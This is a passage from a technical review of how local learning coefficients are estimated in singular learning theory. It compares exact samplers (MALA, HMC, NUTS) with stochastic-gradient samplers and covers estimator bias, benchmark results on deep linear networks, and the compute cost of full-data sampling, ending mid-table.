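Integrating out w₂ leaves w₁ with a density proportional to exp(−γw₁²/2)/√(2tw₁² + γ). Averaging the expression above over that density gives

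λ̂ = ½ + z − z K₁(z)/K₀(z), with z = γ²/(8t)

where K₀ and K₁ are modified Bessel functions of the second kind. When t is large, z is tiny and zK₁(z) is almost exactly 1, so

λ̂ ≈ ½ − 1/K₀(γ²/(8t))

K₀ grows very slowly as its argument shrinks. Here it is approximately log t − 2 log γ + 2.2, so the error falls only as 1/log t. The table gives the value that perfect sampling would return.

| γ | t = 1,000 | t = 72,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
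|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

At γ = 1, getting within 0.05 of the true λ requires a t of about 54 million, which corresponds to roughly a billion data points, and getting within 0.01 requires a t of about 3 × 10^42.

The logarithm in the volume law causes most of this gap. The estimator measures how fast the volume V(δ) grows with the tolerance δ. At a finite δ, the slope of log V against log δ is λ − (m − 1)/log(1/δ), which equals λ only in the limit as δ goes to 0, unless m is 1. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives the matching formula for the posterior average, λ̂ ≈ λ − (m − 1)/log t. The spring does not cause this part of the gap, since replacing it with a square with sides of length 2 still gives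 0.39 at t = 1,000.

Lau and colleagues start from an idealised version of the estimator that would do worse. It subtracts nL_n(w*) from the free energy (minus the log of the posterior's normalising constant) and divides the result by log n. The free energy contains the term −(m − 1) log log n. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) shows that the expected posterior average at β = 1/log n does not. With a million data points and m = 2, this term would lower the idealised estimate by 0.19, compared with about 0.09 from Cullen and colleagues' formula.

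For a large network the multiplicity usually matters much less. The error is about (m − 1)/log t and does not depend on λ, so at m = 2 it is 20 per cent of a λ of 1/2 but negligible next to a λ of 1,000. It could still be noticeable if m is large. Lau and colleagues computed theoretical values for random deep linear networks, most of which are singular, and many of which have m above 1.

### Close to λ for the wrong reason

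Suppose a chain stays more than 0.3 from the centre of the cross, out along its arms. At t = 1,000 and γ = 1, its estimate would be 0.499. This is much closer to λ than the estimate from perfect sampling, even though the chain misses the 44 per cent of the posterior that lies closer in, where t times the excess loss averages only about 0.25.

The agreement is a coincidence of this loss. Partway along an arm, the loss is flat in one direction and quadratic in the other, so λ is 1/2 there too, with m = 1. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4 at the origin and along the w₁ axis, but 1/2 at other points on the w₂ axis. A chain stuck on the w₂ axis would give an estimate double the right answer.

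This undermines a natural way of testing samplers. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) quotes Watanabe's suggestion that a known λ would be "a good index" of how accurately a Markov chain approximates a singular posterior. Comparing estimates with a known λ is useful for detecting large failures, but it can miss small ones because the sampler's error can cancel the estimator's error, as it does on the arms.

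Imai's experiments show that the estimator can have an error even with a sampler that is exact in the limit. They used HMC in Stan to fit a mixture of two normal distributions to data from a single one, for which λ is 3/4. The estimator was the posterior variance of tL_n, which also equals λ under the gamma approximation. Over 1,000 simulated datasets of each size, the average estimate was 0.835 with 50 data points and 0.764 with 1,000. Averaging the estimates from 100 datasets at a time reduced the spread by a factor of about ten but didn't change the bias. The estimates here were too high on average, so finite data can bias an estimate in either direction.

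Imai also used a Metropolis sampler to test reduced rank regression, which is a deep linear network with two layers. When the model's rank was higher than the true rank (the degenerate case), all ten average estimates were too low, by 0.08 to 0.35 on values between 8 and 17. When the ranks matched, four of the five averages were within 0.02 of λ. The pattern suggests a bias specific to degenerate models, but comparing the estimates with λ can't show whether the estimator or slow mixing causes it.

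For deep linear networks, it also matters which λ the estimates are compared with. Aoyagi's formula gives the global learning coefficient, which is the smallest local coefficient over all the global minima. Lau and colleagues compared it with estimates at randomly chosen minima, and say that they don't expect the local values to differ much but don't know this for certain. Hitchcock and Hoogland construct special parameters at which the local coefficient equals the global one, and use a different formula for generic parameters, where the two may differ.

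### Choosing γ and t

In the table, increasing γ tenfold has nearly the same effect as reducing t a hundredfold, because the answer depends only on γ²/t. A user could therefore halve an estimate without changing the sampler or the network. Cullen and colleagues warn that localisation "changes the target" and recommend raising t before adding any localisation. Their experiments used t = 30 and γ = 5. On the cross, perfect sampling at those settings would give 0.19.

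They rightly use these estimates for comparisons. When they varied only γ and the SGLD step size on a single trained model, the estimates differed by orders of magnitude. They conclude that exact comparisons with theory are difficult and that comparisons between estimates need identical settings.

Raising t has a price of its own, because it gives more weight to the random gap between the training loss and the population loss. In Watanabe's expansion at β = 1/log n, this gap adds

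U_n √(λ/(2 log n))

to the estimate, where U_n is a random number with mean zero that depends on the dataset. For λ = 100 and a million data points, the factor multiplying U_n is about 1.9. No amount of sampling reduces it, because every draw uses the same dataset. If β were 1 instead, the same formula would give a factor of about 7.

A small t has the opposite problem. At γ = 1, a direction where the training loss has curvature 0.01 contributes almost the full 1/2 when t = 72,000, but only 0.12 when t = 30.

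No single temperature is correct for every problem. Watanabe defines the optimal β as the one at which the posterior average equals the free energy exactly. This β agrees with 1/log n only to leading order, and its higher-order terms depend on the true distribution, the model, the prior and the sample. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel and McKeone, 2015) describes finding the optimal β as generally intractable. It reports that 1/log n performs adequately with informative priors but can systematically overestimate the evidence for a model, particularly in small samples. This finding concerns model comparison, but λ̂ uses the same average at the same temperature.

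Other estimators replace one of these errors with another. Watanabe's alternative divides the difference between the average losses at two temperatures by the difference in 1/β. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) points out that this divisor is small, which inflates the variance. It proposes an estimator that divides by log n instead and needs no tuning of β. It also finds that an outlying draw affects Imai's variance-based estimator quadratically but the new one only linearly.

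### When w* is not a minimum

Barajas-Solano notes that λ̂ is positive because w* is a local minimum of the training loss. This is true as long as the draws stay where the loss is at least L_n(w*). In practice w* is wherever training stopped, and the loss there can be noticeably higher than at the nearest minimum.

If the loss is quadratic along one direction, localisation is negligible, and w* lies b posterior standard deviations from the minimum, then that direction contributes ½ − ½b² to the estimate, which is negative when b exceeds 1. For the whole network, the estimate falls by t times the difference between L_n(w*) and the minimum loss. At t = 72,000, a checkpoint loss 0.001 above the minimum lowers the estimate by 72.

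This affects the most common application, tracking λ̂ through training, because most checkpoints are not minima. A short chain may not reach the lower loss, so its estimate can look plausible. A better sampler reaches it and gives a lower or even negative estimate. Both chains have the same target distribution, and the lower estimate is the more accurate one for λ̂.

The parameter that generated the data is usually not a minimum of the training loss either. In a regular model with noisy labels, an estimate made at that parameter averages 1 − 1/log n times the true learning coefficient, which is about 7 per cent too low with a million data points. The deep linear networks that Lau and colleagues tested didn't have this problem, because their labels contained no noise and so the true parameter fitted every example exactly.

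Imai's variance-based estimator can't be negative, because it never uses L_n(w*), but a chain can still settle around a different solution. The variance then describes that solution, and the move can't be detected from the estimate. On the cross at t = 1,000, the estimator would give 0.38 even with perfect sampling, so it doesn't avoid the multiplicity error either.

### Chains that leave the neighbourhood

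*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reports chains that left w* altogether. The network compresses six features into two dimensions and reconstructs them. Each feature corresponds to a vector in the plane, and at many solutions these vectors point to the corners of a regular polygon. λ is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon, so the estimates can be checked against known values.

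Chen and colleagues first ran SGLD for 500 steps with γ = 1 and got negative estimates at some of the most degenerate solutions. Each gradient used the full dataset, so minibatch noise was not the cause. The loss traces showed chains dropping from the starting solution into a region of lower loss, which they attribute to a badly chosen step size.

For a second set of estimates, they tuned the step size for each group of solutions, ran ten chains of 10,000 steps, and discarded any chain with more than 5 per cent of its draws below the starting loss. The estimates were 7.7 for the pentagon and 9.0 for the hexagon, which are 10 and 6 per cent too high. The ordering of the solutions by degeneracy largely matched the theory.

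Smaller steps keep an SGLD chain near w* partly by reducing its excess noise and partly by slowing it down. With an exact sampler, they keep the chain near w* only by slowing it down, since the step size doesn't change the distribution being sampled. If the localised posterior includes another basin, a long enough chain will reach it.

The spring does not always keep a perfect sampler near w*. Suppose a second basin of the same shape lies at a distance of 2 from w*, with a loss lower by 0.001. At γ = 1, the spring adds 2 to U in that basin, while the lower loss subtracts 72 at t = 72,000. The second basin therefore holds practically all the probability. A perfect sampler would spend almost no time around w*, and the estimate would be the second basin's λ minus 72. Making the basin around w* more probable would take a γ above 36, and a γ of 36 already halves the contribution of any direction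 where tμ is 36.

A sampler that mixes better reaches the second basin sooner. To cross a barrier, a chain needs unusually high energy in the right direction, and each new momentum draw in HMC is another attempt. Judging roughly by their speeds in the earlier example with flat directions, HMC makes about sixty attempts for each one MALA makes. Exchange Monte Carlo would be faster still, since it is designed to move between separated regions.

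Many SGLD estimates are probably local because the chain moves slowly, as well as because of γ. This can work well if the chain explores its basin quickly and rarely leaves it, but the run length is then part of the estimate's definition. Lau and colleagues suggest shorter chains or smaller steps to fix negative values, and note that both risk exploring too little.

Discarding chains that fall below the starting loss helps only when the fall is large compared with λ. It suits the polygon solutions, where λ is below 10. Suppose instead that a network has λ = 100 in both basins, and that the minimum of tL_n is 50 lower in the second basin. Draws from the second basin then have tL_n about 50 ± 10 above its starting value, so practically none fall below it. The chain is kept, and the estimate is 50 instead of 100.

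The theory defines λ within a closed ball around w* that contains no point of lower loss, but λ can still depend on the size of that ball. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that measuring a local coefficient requires choosing a scale, and that the coefficient of a region is the smallest of the local coefficients inside it. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, a small ball around a point on the w₂ axis away from the origin gives 1/2, but a ball large enough to include the origin gives 1/4.

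Lau and colleagues prove that, with a spring instead of a ball, the posterior average matches the free energy of the spring-localised model to leading order, with some coefficient λ̃. They conjecture that λ̃ equals the local learning coefficient, but leave the conditions on γ to future work. Some condition is clearly necessary, because if γ stays fixed while n grows, the spring's penalty on any distant point also stays fixed, while the advantage of a lower loss grows with t. Eventually the lowest minimum anywhere dominates the posterior.

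Confining an exact sampler to a ball makes the estimate local but still requires choosing a radius. Any draw with a lower training loss than w* is direct evidence that the ball is too large or that w* is not a minimum of the training loss.

### What exactness does fix

Once an exact sampler has converged, its average depends only on the data, w*, t and γ, and on the ball if there is one. It does not depend on the step size or batch size. If the estimate still differs from λ, the cause is in the estimator, and the user can look for it by changing one setting at a time.

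Cullen and colleagues correct for multiplicity by computing λ̂ at several values of t, fitting a straight line against 1/log t, and taking the intercept. With perfect sampling of the cross at t = 1,000 and t = 10,000, the estimates are 0.39 and 0.41 and the intercept is 0.48. The extrapolation removes most of the bias, but it multiplies the standard error by five, so it needs long chains.

The same procedure can fail with unadjusted Langevin steps, because their discretisation error also changes with t. With ten quadratic directions, λ = 5 and there is no multiplicity error to correct. A fixed step size that makes the estimate 1 per cent too high at t = 1,000 makes it 11 per cent too high at t = 10,000, which gives an intercept of 7.1. An exact sampler gives 5 at both temperatures, so its intercept is also 5.

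It also follows that the best test of a sampler is the correct posterior average, where someone can compute it, and not λ itself.

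## Do exact and stochastic-gradient samplers give different estimates in practice?

On a small ReLU network, MALA and SGLD gave nearly the same LLC estimates. However, the labels in that test contained no noise, which removes most of SGLD's disadvantage, and the network's true λ is unknown. In models with a known λ, SGLD tends to underestimate it at the most degenerate points, probably because the chains take small steps and stop early, which is also a problem for MALA.

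### MALA and SGLD on the same network

Furman and Lau compared MALA and SGLD directly, and Lau and colleagues included the comparison as an appendix to their paper. The network has ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and ten outputs, with 800 weights and no biases. Furman and Lau drew w* from a normal distribution and the inputs from a uniform one, and used the network's outputs at w* as the labels. They then estimated the LLC at w* for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. Both samplers used a step size of ε = 0.00001 and t = n / log n. SGLD used batches of 32, while MALA used the full dataset.

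The estimates agreed at every dataset size. Lau and colleagues find this surprising because the comparison "rather stacks the odds against" SGLD, which uses only 32 examples at a time.

The noise-free labels help SGLD, though. The gradient of one example's loss is proportional to the network's error on that example. At w* every error is zero, so every batch gives the same gradient, and batch noise appears only as the chain moves away from w*. At n = 100,000, t is about 8,700, so even a λ of 400 gives an average excess loss below 0.05. Under a Gaussian likelihood with unit variance, this is a squared error of about 0.01 for each of the ten outputs. If the labels had unit-variance noise, the squared error would be about 1, and the variance of the gradient noise would be about a hundred times larger.

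A rough model shows how much this could matter. The output doesn't change if we multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. With 40 hidden units, at least 40 of the 800 directions at w* are therefore flat. If the other 760 all have curvature 1 and the chains run long enough to settle, the formulas for quadratic directions predict the estimates in the table.

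| n | MALA | SGLD, noise-free labels | SGLD, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 363 | 363 | 363 |
| 10,000 | 380 | 383 | 420 |
| 100,000 | 380 | 410 | 2,800 |

With noise-free labels, the two samplers' estimates differ by at most 8 per cent. With noisy labels and the same settings, SGLD's estimate at n = 100,000 is seven times too high. Agreement in the noise-free case is therefore weak evidence that the samplers would agree on tasks like language modelling, where no network can drive the loss to zero.

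The small step size also makes agreement likely. In this model, MALA would accept more than 99 per cent of proposals up to n = 10,000, and 93 per cent at n = 100,000. A MALA chain that accepts every proposal is an unadjusted Langevin chain, so for most of the dataset sizes the accept-or-reject step would make almost no difference, and the test would compare full gradients with batch gradients. A real network has some steeper directions, so its acceptance rate would be lower, but neither paper reports acceptance rates.

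Both papers also omit the chain length, which matters because both chains start at w*. At this step size, a direction of curvature 1 takes about 23 steps to relax at n = 100,000 but about 8,800 at n = 100. A direction confined only by the spring takes about 200,000 steps at γ = 1. A perfectly flat direction adds nothing to the estimate by itself, but moving along it can change the curvature in other directions, as it does in the arms of the cross. Two chains that stop too soon would both miss this change, and their estimates would still agree.

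The comparison shows that small batches add little error when a network fits its data exactly and the steps are small. Since λ is unknown for this network, we can't tell from the comparison whether either estimate is close to it.

### Stochastic-gradient samplers on deep linear networks

Deep linear networks do have a known λ, and Hitchcock and Hoogland used them to compare five samplers:

- **SGLD**, in its plain form.
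- **RMSPropSGLD**, which preconditions SGLD with a running average of each weight's squared gradient, so that weights with small gradients take longer steps.
- **AdamSGLD**, which adapts SGLD's drift in the manner of Adam, a common training algorithm.
- **SGHMC**, which gives the chain momentum and adds friction to counteract the batch noise.
- **SGNHT**, which also uses momentum but adjusts the friction as it runs, to keep the kinetic energy at the right level.

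The benchmark measures how far stochastic-gradient samplers' estimates are from λ, and whether the error depends on the type of minimum. None of the five samplers has an accept-or-reject step, so the benchmark can't show whether MALA or HMC would do better.

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested two types of optimal parameter. At a special parameter, every layer has the lowest rank that still lets the network compute its target function. These are the most degenerate optimal parameters, and λ is smallest there. At a generic parameter, the layers have randomly chosen ranks, and the minimum is usually less degenerate. Aoyagi's formula gives λ at special parameters for networks of any size. For generic parameters, Hitchcock and Hoogland had to solve a series of integer optimisation problems, which limited them to networks of up to about 10,000 weights.

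They used a million data points, batches of 500, γ = 1 and 50,000 steps, and discarded the first 90 per cent of each chain. They repeated this for 100 networks in each size class.

#### Large networks at special parameters

For networks of about 100,000 to 100 million weights, every sampler had an average error close to zero at some step size. But at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate on average, a significant fraction of its runs broke down numerically. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. Their advantage was clearest at 1 million and 10 million weights, less clear at 100,000, and narrower at 100 million.

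These two samplers were also better at ranking networks by λ, which matters more than accuracy when comparing checkpoints. They ranked networks well even at step sizes too small for accurate estimates. This gives some support to Lau and colleagues' advice to rely on comparisons.

Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSPropSGLD over AdamSGLD because RMSPropSGLD's failures are easier to notice. Above a certain step size, RMSPropSGLD's estimates exceed d/2, the theoretical maximum for λ, by orders of magnitude, and its loss trace shows large spikes. AdamSGLD deteriorates gradually, and its loss traces look normal. On the attention heads where plain SGLD could fail without warning, RMSPropSGLD returned no number when the step size was too large.

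#### Small networks at both types of parameter

The ranking changed on the smaller networks, where SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. SGLD was about as accurate at generic parameters, but it underestimated λ at special ones, and its estimates there varied more. Larger steps didn't help much, because more runs failed. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD systematically overestimated λ at generic parameters, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this.

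The evidence favoring RMSPropSGLD therefore comes from special parameters in large networks. Nobody knows whether it also overestimates λ at generic parameters in networks of that size, because computing the correct values takes too long. A trained network could be at either type of point or something in between, so it is hard to say whether its estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

### Why SGLD underestimates at degenerate points

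Multiplicity lowers an estimate even with perfect sampling, but the effect is too small to explain SGLD's errors here. For example, a network with four layers of width 20 has 1,600 weights. If the target function has rank 5, Aoyagi's results give λ = 158 and m = 4 at a special parameter. At t = 72,000, the correction (m − 1)/log t is 0.27, less than 0.2 per cent of λ. Other finite-data effects could be larger, but nobody has calculated the correct posterior average for these networks.

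Short chains are a more likely cause. Along a direction with almost no gradient, Langevin noise typically moves a chain about √(εT) in T steps. For their deep linear networks with about 1,000 weights, Lau and colleagues used ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 steps, which gives a distance of 0.07. For networks with 100 million weights, they used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 50,000 steps, which gives 0.03. The localising term at γ = 1 would allow a distance of about 1, so the chains covered only a small part of the localised posterior.

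Exploring only a small patch does little harm at a generic parameter. The flat directions run along a smooth set of equally good solutions, and the curvature across that set changes slowly, so a small patch is enough to count the curved directions. At a special parameter, some directions have no curvature at w* and become steep only farther away. The centre of the cross is the simplest example. With n = 100,000, if a chain's two weights have each moved about 0.07, its average of t times the excess loss is roughly 0.2, while the correct posterior average is 0.41.

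MALA would not fix this, because at the same step size it proposes the same small moves and rejects some of them. HMC could, because it does not move as a random walk. The equivalent leapfrog step is η = 0.0007, so 10,000 steps at a typical speed of 1 cover a distance of 7. If this explanation is correct, HMC should give higher estimates than SGLD at special parameters and similar ones at generic parameters.

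The underestimates are clearer in models with two parameters. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* compares exact values of λ with SGLD estimates for polynomial neural networks, whose activation function is a power of the input. Every layer uses the same 2 × 2 weight matrix, whose entries depend on only two parameters. The SGLD estimates used five chains of 10,000 steps with ε = 0.00001 and γ = 1. The table gives the results for networks whose activation function squares the input.

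| Layers | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75% |

SGLD also underestimated λ for cubes and fourth powers whenever it produced an estimate, and it was numerically unstable on the deepest of those networks. The paper cautions that it used only one choice of settings, and SGLD estimates are known to be sensitive to that choice.

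Each additional layer makes the loss flatter around the origin, so a chain has to travel farther before the loss begins to rise. The one-parameter loss w⁴⁰ has λ = 0.025, close to the value for five layers. At t = 72,000, this loss has almost no effect on the chain until |w| reaches about 0.7. In 10,000 steps at ε = 0.00001, a Langevin chain typically moves 0.3, so most chains never reach 0.7. With γ = 1, the spring holds the draws back, so even perfect sampling would underestimate λ, but only by about 17 per cent. A shortfall of 75 per cent would therefore come mostly from the short chain.

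### Estimates from NUTS

In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, a 2020 paper on singular learning theory, Murfet, Wei and colleagues ran NUTS on the 18 weights in the last two layers of a small neural network, keeping the early layers at their trained values. They chose so few weights because they expected the sampler to work well at that size.

Murfet and colleagues were mainly interested in prediction. When predictions are averaged over the whole posterior, their expected error is approximately λ/n, so they plotted the error against 1/n and took the slope as a learning coefficient. They also tried the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. Its errors were at least ten times larger than those of the other methods. This is early evidence that a quadratic approximation fails on singular networks, but it isn't a comparison of exact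 sampling with SGLD.

The heat-equation study by Barajas-Solano used NUTS to compute λ̂ itself, and its estimates stayed near 9.5 regardless of the training batch size, learning rate or random starting weights. The networks were physics-informed, meaning they were trained to minimise the residual, the amount by which a network's output fails to satisfy an equation. Each estimate came from two chains and a fixed set of 256 points. The study has no SGLD estimates for comparison, the network's true λ is unknown, and the paper reports no R-hat, effective sample size or count of divergent trajectories.

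The size of the network is also unclear. The paper describes two hidden layers of 50 units but reports 20,601 parameters. With two inputs and one output, that architecture would have only 2,751 parameters. Three hidden layers of 100 units would give exactly 20,601.

A more important issue is the assumed noise. The likelihood models each residual as a normal variable with standard deviation σ, which Barajas-Solano set to 1. The trained network's mean squared residual was about 0.00002, so its typical residual was around 0.004. With 256 points, t is 46, and an estimate of 9.5 means that the mean squared residual averaged about 0.4 over the posterior, more than 20,000 times the trained network's value. The draws therefore came mostly from networks that solve the equation far less accurately, and the estimate provides little information about the immediate surroundings of the trained solution.

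Barajas-Solano chose σ = 1 as a conservative value and says it isn't obvious whether this overestimates or underestimates the LLC. Reducing σ to 0.1 gave slightly higher estimates. At σ = 0.01, many estimates were negative, which indicates that the chains had found lower losses than at w*. An exact sampler does not remove this dependence on σ, because σ is part of the target distribution.

The agreement between training runs still suggests either that the solutions have similar geometry or that the posterior is too wide to distinguish them. Repeating the estimates with SGLD would require little computation, since the dataset has only 256 points. It would also be a better test than Furman and Lau's in one respect, because the trained network doesn't fit its data exactly.

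### A minibatch sampler that nearly matches HMC

Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Langevin dynamics for sampling of feedforward neural networks trained with minibatches*, tried to keep the benefits of small batches without the extra noise. Their sampler has momentum and friction, like SGHMC. It periodically measures the variance of each weight's batch noise and sets the weights' masses so that this noise is a small fraction of the total. It then injects that much less noise of its own, so the total stays at the level the target distribution requires. The method has no accept-or-reject step and is exact only as the step size goes to zero.

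They tested it against HMC on a ReLU classifier with 11,160 weights and 55,800 training examples, using 1 per cent of the data in each batch. The batch noise was close to Gaussian, as the method assumes. Across a range of temperatures, the average loss, training error and squared size of the weights were within about 2 per cent of HMC's values. The difference in loss grew slightly at low temperatures, where chains can get stuck in local minima.

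This is good evidence that small batches don't have to distort the posterior much, and unlike the comparison by Furman and Lau it doesn't depend on the network fitting its labels exactly. However, Zambon and colleagues did not estimate λ, and an error of 2 per cent in the average loss can be a much larger error in λ̂. The LLC estimate uses only the excess over L_n(w*), so the relative error is

2% × E[L_n(w)] / (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*))

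If a sampler's average loss is 2 per cent too high and the loss at w* is zero, λ̂ is also 2 per cent too high. But if a language model has a loss of 3 at w*, with λ = 100 and t = 72,000, the correct average loss is 3.0014. A sampler whose average is 2 per cent too high returns about 3.06, which gives an estimate of about 4,400 instead of 100. In practice the sampler's error may shrink along with the excess loss, but an average loss accurate to 2 per cent doesn't show that it does.

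The temperatures also differ from those in LLC estimation. Much of the study uses a temperature of 10⁻⁶, or t = 1,000,000, whereas LLC estimation uses t = n / log n, which is about 5,100 for 55,800 examples. A direct test of λ̂ would need to run both samplers at this lower t, with a spring centred on a trained solution.

Zambon and colleagues also compared samplers on networks of about 100,000 and 1 million weights. For these networks, they chose each approximate sampler's settings to maximise its speed while keeping its average loss within 2 per cent of HMC's. The agreement in loss therefore results from how they chose the settings and is not independent evidence of accuracy.

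Even with similar losses, the samplers didn't draw from the same distribution. On the largest network, the average squared size of the weights was about 30 per cent higher for SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning than for the controlled sampler. This may be because the preconditioner depends on position, which changes the stationary distribution unless the update includes a correction term. Zambon and colleagues left that term out, as the preconditioner's inventors recommend for practical use. The same effect might also contribute to RMSPropSGLD's overestimates at generic parameters in the deep linear networks.

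### Where to find known answers for a fairer test

A fairer comparison would use noisy labels, several step sizes, chains long enough to settle, and a model whose true λ is known. It would also report MALA's acceptance rate. Deep linear networks are the obvious choice for large models, since λ is known at special parameters even in networks with 100 million weights.

Deep linear networks don't cover every kind of degeneracy, however. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that λ in these networks is always half the local codimension, which is the dimension of the parameter space minus the dimension of the set of optimal parameters. In general, this is only an upper bound. For example, the loss w⁴ has codimension 1, so the bound is 1/2, but λ = 1/4. A sampler could do well on every deep linear network and still fail at minima where the loss rises as a fourth power.

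Theorists have also derived exact values of λ for particular mixture models, networks with one hidden layer, restricted Boltzmann machines, Bayesian networks and factor analysis models. Imai's HMC experiments with mixtures of normal distributions used one of these values. Repeating those experiments with SGLD would give a small comparison of exact and stochastic-gradient sampling where λ is known.

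The algorithm in *Exact Algebraic Computation* adds a large supply of models with two parameters. It handles any model whose excess loss behaves like a polynomial near w*, and works from a diagram of that polynomial:

1. Plot each term w₁ⁱw₂ʲ as the point (i, j).
2. Shade everything above and to the right of each point, and fill in the shape to make it convex.
3. Find the point (δ, δ) where the diagonal line i = j enters the shaded region. In suitable coordinates, λ = 1/δ.

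For w₁²w₂⁴, the only point is (2, 4). The diagonal enters the region above and to the right of it at (4, 4), so λ = 1/4.

Some polynomials need a change of coordinates first. The polynomial network with one layer leads to

(w₁ + w₂)² + 2w₁⁴ + w₂⁴

In these coordinates, the diagonal enters at (1, 1), which gives the wrong value, λ = 1, because the loss is much flatter along the line w₁ + w₂ = 0. Replacing w₁ + w₂ with a new variable y leaves y² and 3w₁⁴ as the terms that matter. The diagonal now enters at (4/3, 4/3), so λ = 3/4. The algorithm finds these substitutions automatically. The paper proves a limit on how many it needs and gives a rule for cases where they would otherwise go on forever.

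In a two-parameter model, a fine grid over the parameters gives the correct posterior average to high precision, so one can separate the sampler's error from the estimator's. Any difference between SGLD and the grid comes from the sampler, while if MALA matches the grid but not λ, the error comes from the estimator. To get such a model from a larger network, the paper suggests freezing all but two of the weights and computing λ exactly for those two, provided that the loss has a suitable polynomial form.

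When the true λ of a larger model is unknown, one way to check an estimator is to rescale adjacent layers of a ReLU network, which leaves λ unchanged. Lau and colleagues varied the scale over eight orders of magnitude, and their SGLD estimates stayed constant. But they set the preconditioner by hand using the known scale, so the result is evidence of consistency more than of accuracy.

Another check follows from integration by parts. For any smooth loss, the correct localised posterior satisfies

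E[(w − w*)·∇U(w)] = d

where d is the number of weights. The left-hand side needs only gradients, and a fresh batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. In the earlier model with 800 weights, SGLD with noisy labels at n = 100,000 would give about 5,700 instead of 800, which exposes the problem without knowing λ.

A short chain can fail this check even if its LLC estimate is accurate. Flat directions contribute to the total through the spring, so a chain that has moved only 0.07 from w* will give a total far below d. The check is less useful for detecting missed regions, because a chain that has settled in one of several well-separated basins will still give a total close to d.

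## What does full-data sampling cost, and at what model size does it stop being feasible?

A fairer comparison of samplers needs full-data chains that run long enough to settle. HMC can run such chains on a single graphics processor (GPU) for networks of up to about 100,000 weights, but in a 2026 test with a million weights, the sampler barely moved. There is good evidence of convergence only for networks of up to around 10,000 weights. These limits are approximate because the compute required depends as much on the size of the dataset as on the size of the model.

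### Counting gradients

Leaving warm-up aside, the computation for one estimate is

(cost per example) × n × (leapfrog steps per draw) × (draws per effective draw) × (effective draws)

MALA takes one step per draw. In a fully connected network, computing the gradient for one example takes about 6d arithmetic operations, two per weight in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Convolutional networks need more because they apply each weight at many positions in an image.

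With n = 100,000 and batches of 32, one full-data gradient uses as much data as 3,125 minibatch gradients. A NUTS draw that reaches ten doublings can need 1,023 full-data gradients, which use as much data as 3.2 million minibatch gradients. Hitchcock and Hoogland's SGLD chains each took 50,000 steps with batches of 500 from a million examples, which is 25 passes through the data. On the same dataset, a 1,023-gradient NUTS draw would use as much data as 41 of those chains.

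Furman and Lau timed MALA against SGLD on their 800-weight network and found SGLD significantly faster, especially on large datasets. They describe full-gradient methods as too slow to be feasible for deep linear networks with 100 million weights.

Successive draws are also correlated. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) reports that NUTS on neural networks typically yields an effective sample size of about 10 per cent of the draws. At that rate, an effective sample size of 400 would need about 4,000 draws. The paper also reports that NUTS warm-up often takes more than 90,000 gradient evaluations.

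LLC estimation often needs fewer draws. Under the gamma approximation, N effective draws give λ̂ a relative standard error of 1/√(λN), so an error of 1 per cent needs 10,000/λ effective draws, or 100 for λ = 100 and one for λ = 10,000. In a large network, most of the computation therefore goes into warm-up and checking that the chain has settled.

The table gives the time to compute 100,000 full-data gradients on a chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. NUTS needs roughly that many gradients for warm-up alone.

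| Weights | Data | Operations per full gradient | Time for 100,000 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 examples | 6 × 10⁹ | 6 seconds |
| 1 million | 1 million examples | 6 × 10¹² | 1.7 hours |
| 100 million | 1 million examples | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 7 days |
| 1 billion | 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 190 years |

The first row underestimates the time, since a small network can't use a large chip's full capacity. Splitting the data across 1,000 chips would reduce the time in the last row to about ten weeks, for one estimate at one checkpoint. All four rows assume that 100,000 gradients are enough, but whether they are depends on the shape of the posterior.

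### Why more data costs more than its share

A larger dataset makes the estimator less biased, because t = n / log n grows with it. On the cross-shaped loss w₁²w₂² at γ = 1, where the true λ is 0.5, perfect sampling gives an estimate of 0.39 with 10,000 data points and 0.43 with a million. But each full-data gradient takes 100 times as much computation with the larger dataset.

The chain also needs more steps. The curvature of U in the steepest directions grows in proportion to t, so the leapfrog step must shrink as 1/√t, while the spring keeps the width of the flat directions fixed. Between these two dataset sizes t grows 67-fold, so crossing a flat direction takes about eight times as many leapfrog steps. HMC's total compute therefore rises about 800-fold to remove a third of the error. For MALA, the number of steps grows in proportion to t, so its total compute rises about 6,700-fold.

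### How cost grows with the number of weights

For independent, identically distributed coordinates, the theory of step sizes gives simple rates for how computation grows with d. Dinh and colleagues state the two HMC rates, and the MALA rate follows from its d^(−1/3) step-size rule. The part of this growth that is linear in d also applies to SGLD, because every sampler's gradient takes more computation in a larger network. The last column shows the additional growth for the exact samplers.

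| Sampler and target | Cost grows as | Extra factor from 10⁴ to 10⁸ weights |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, smooth | d^(5/4) | 10 |
| MALA, smooth | d^(4/3) | 22 |
| HMC, with kinks | d^(3/2) | 100 |

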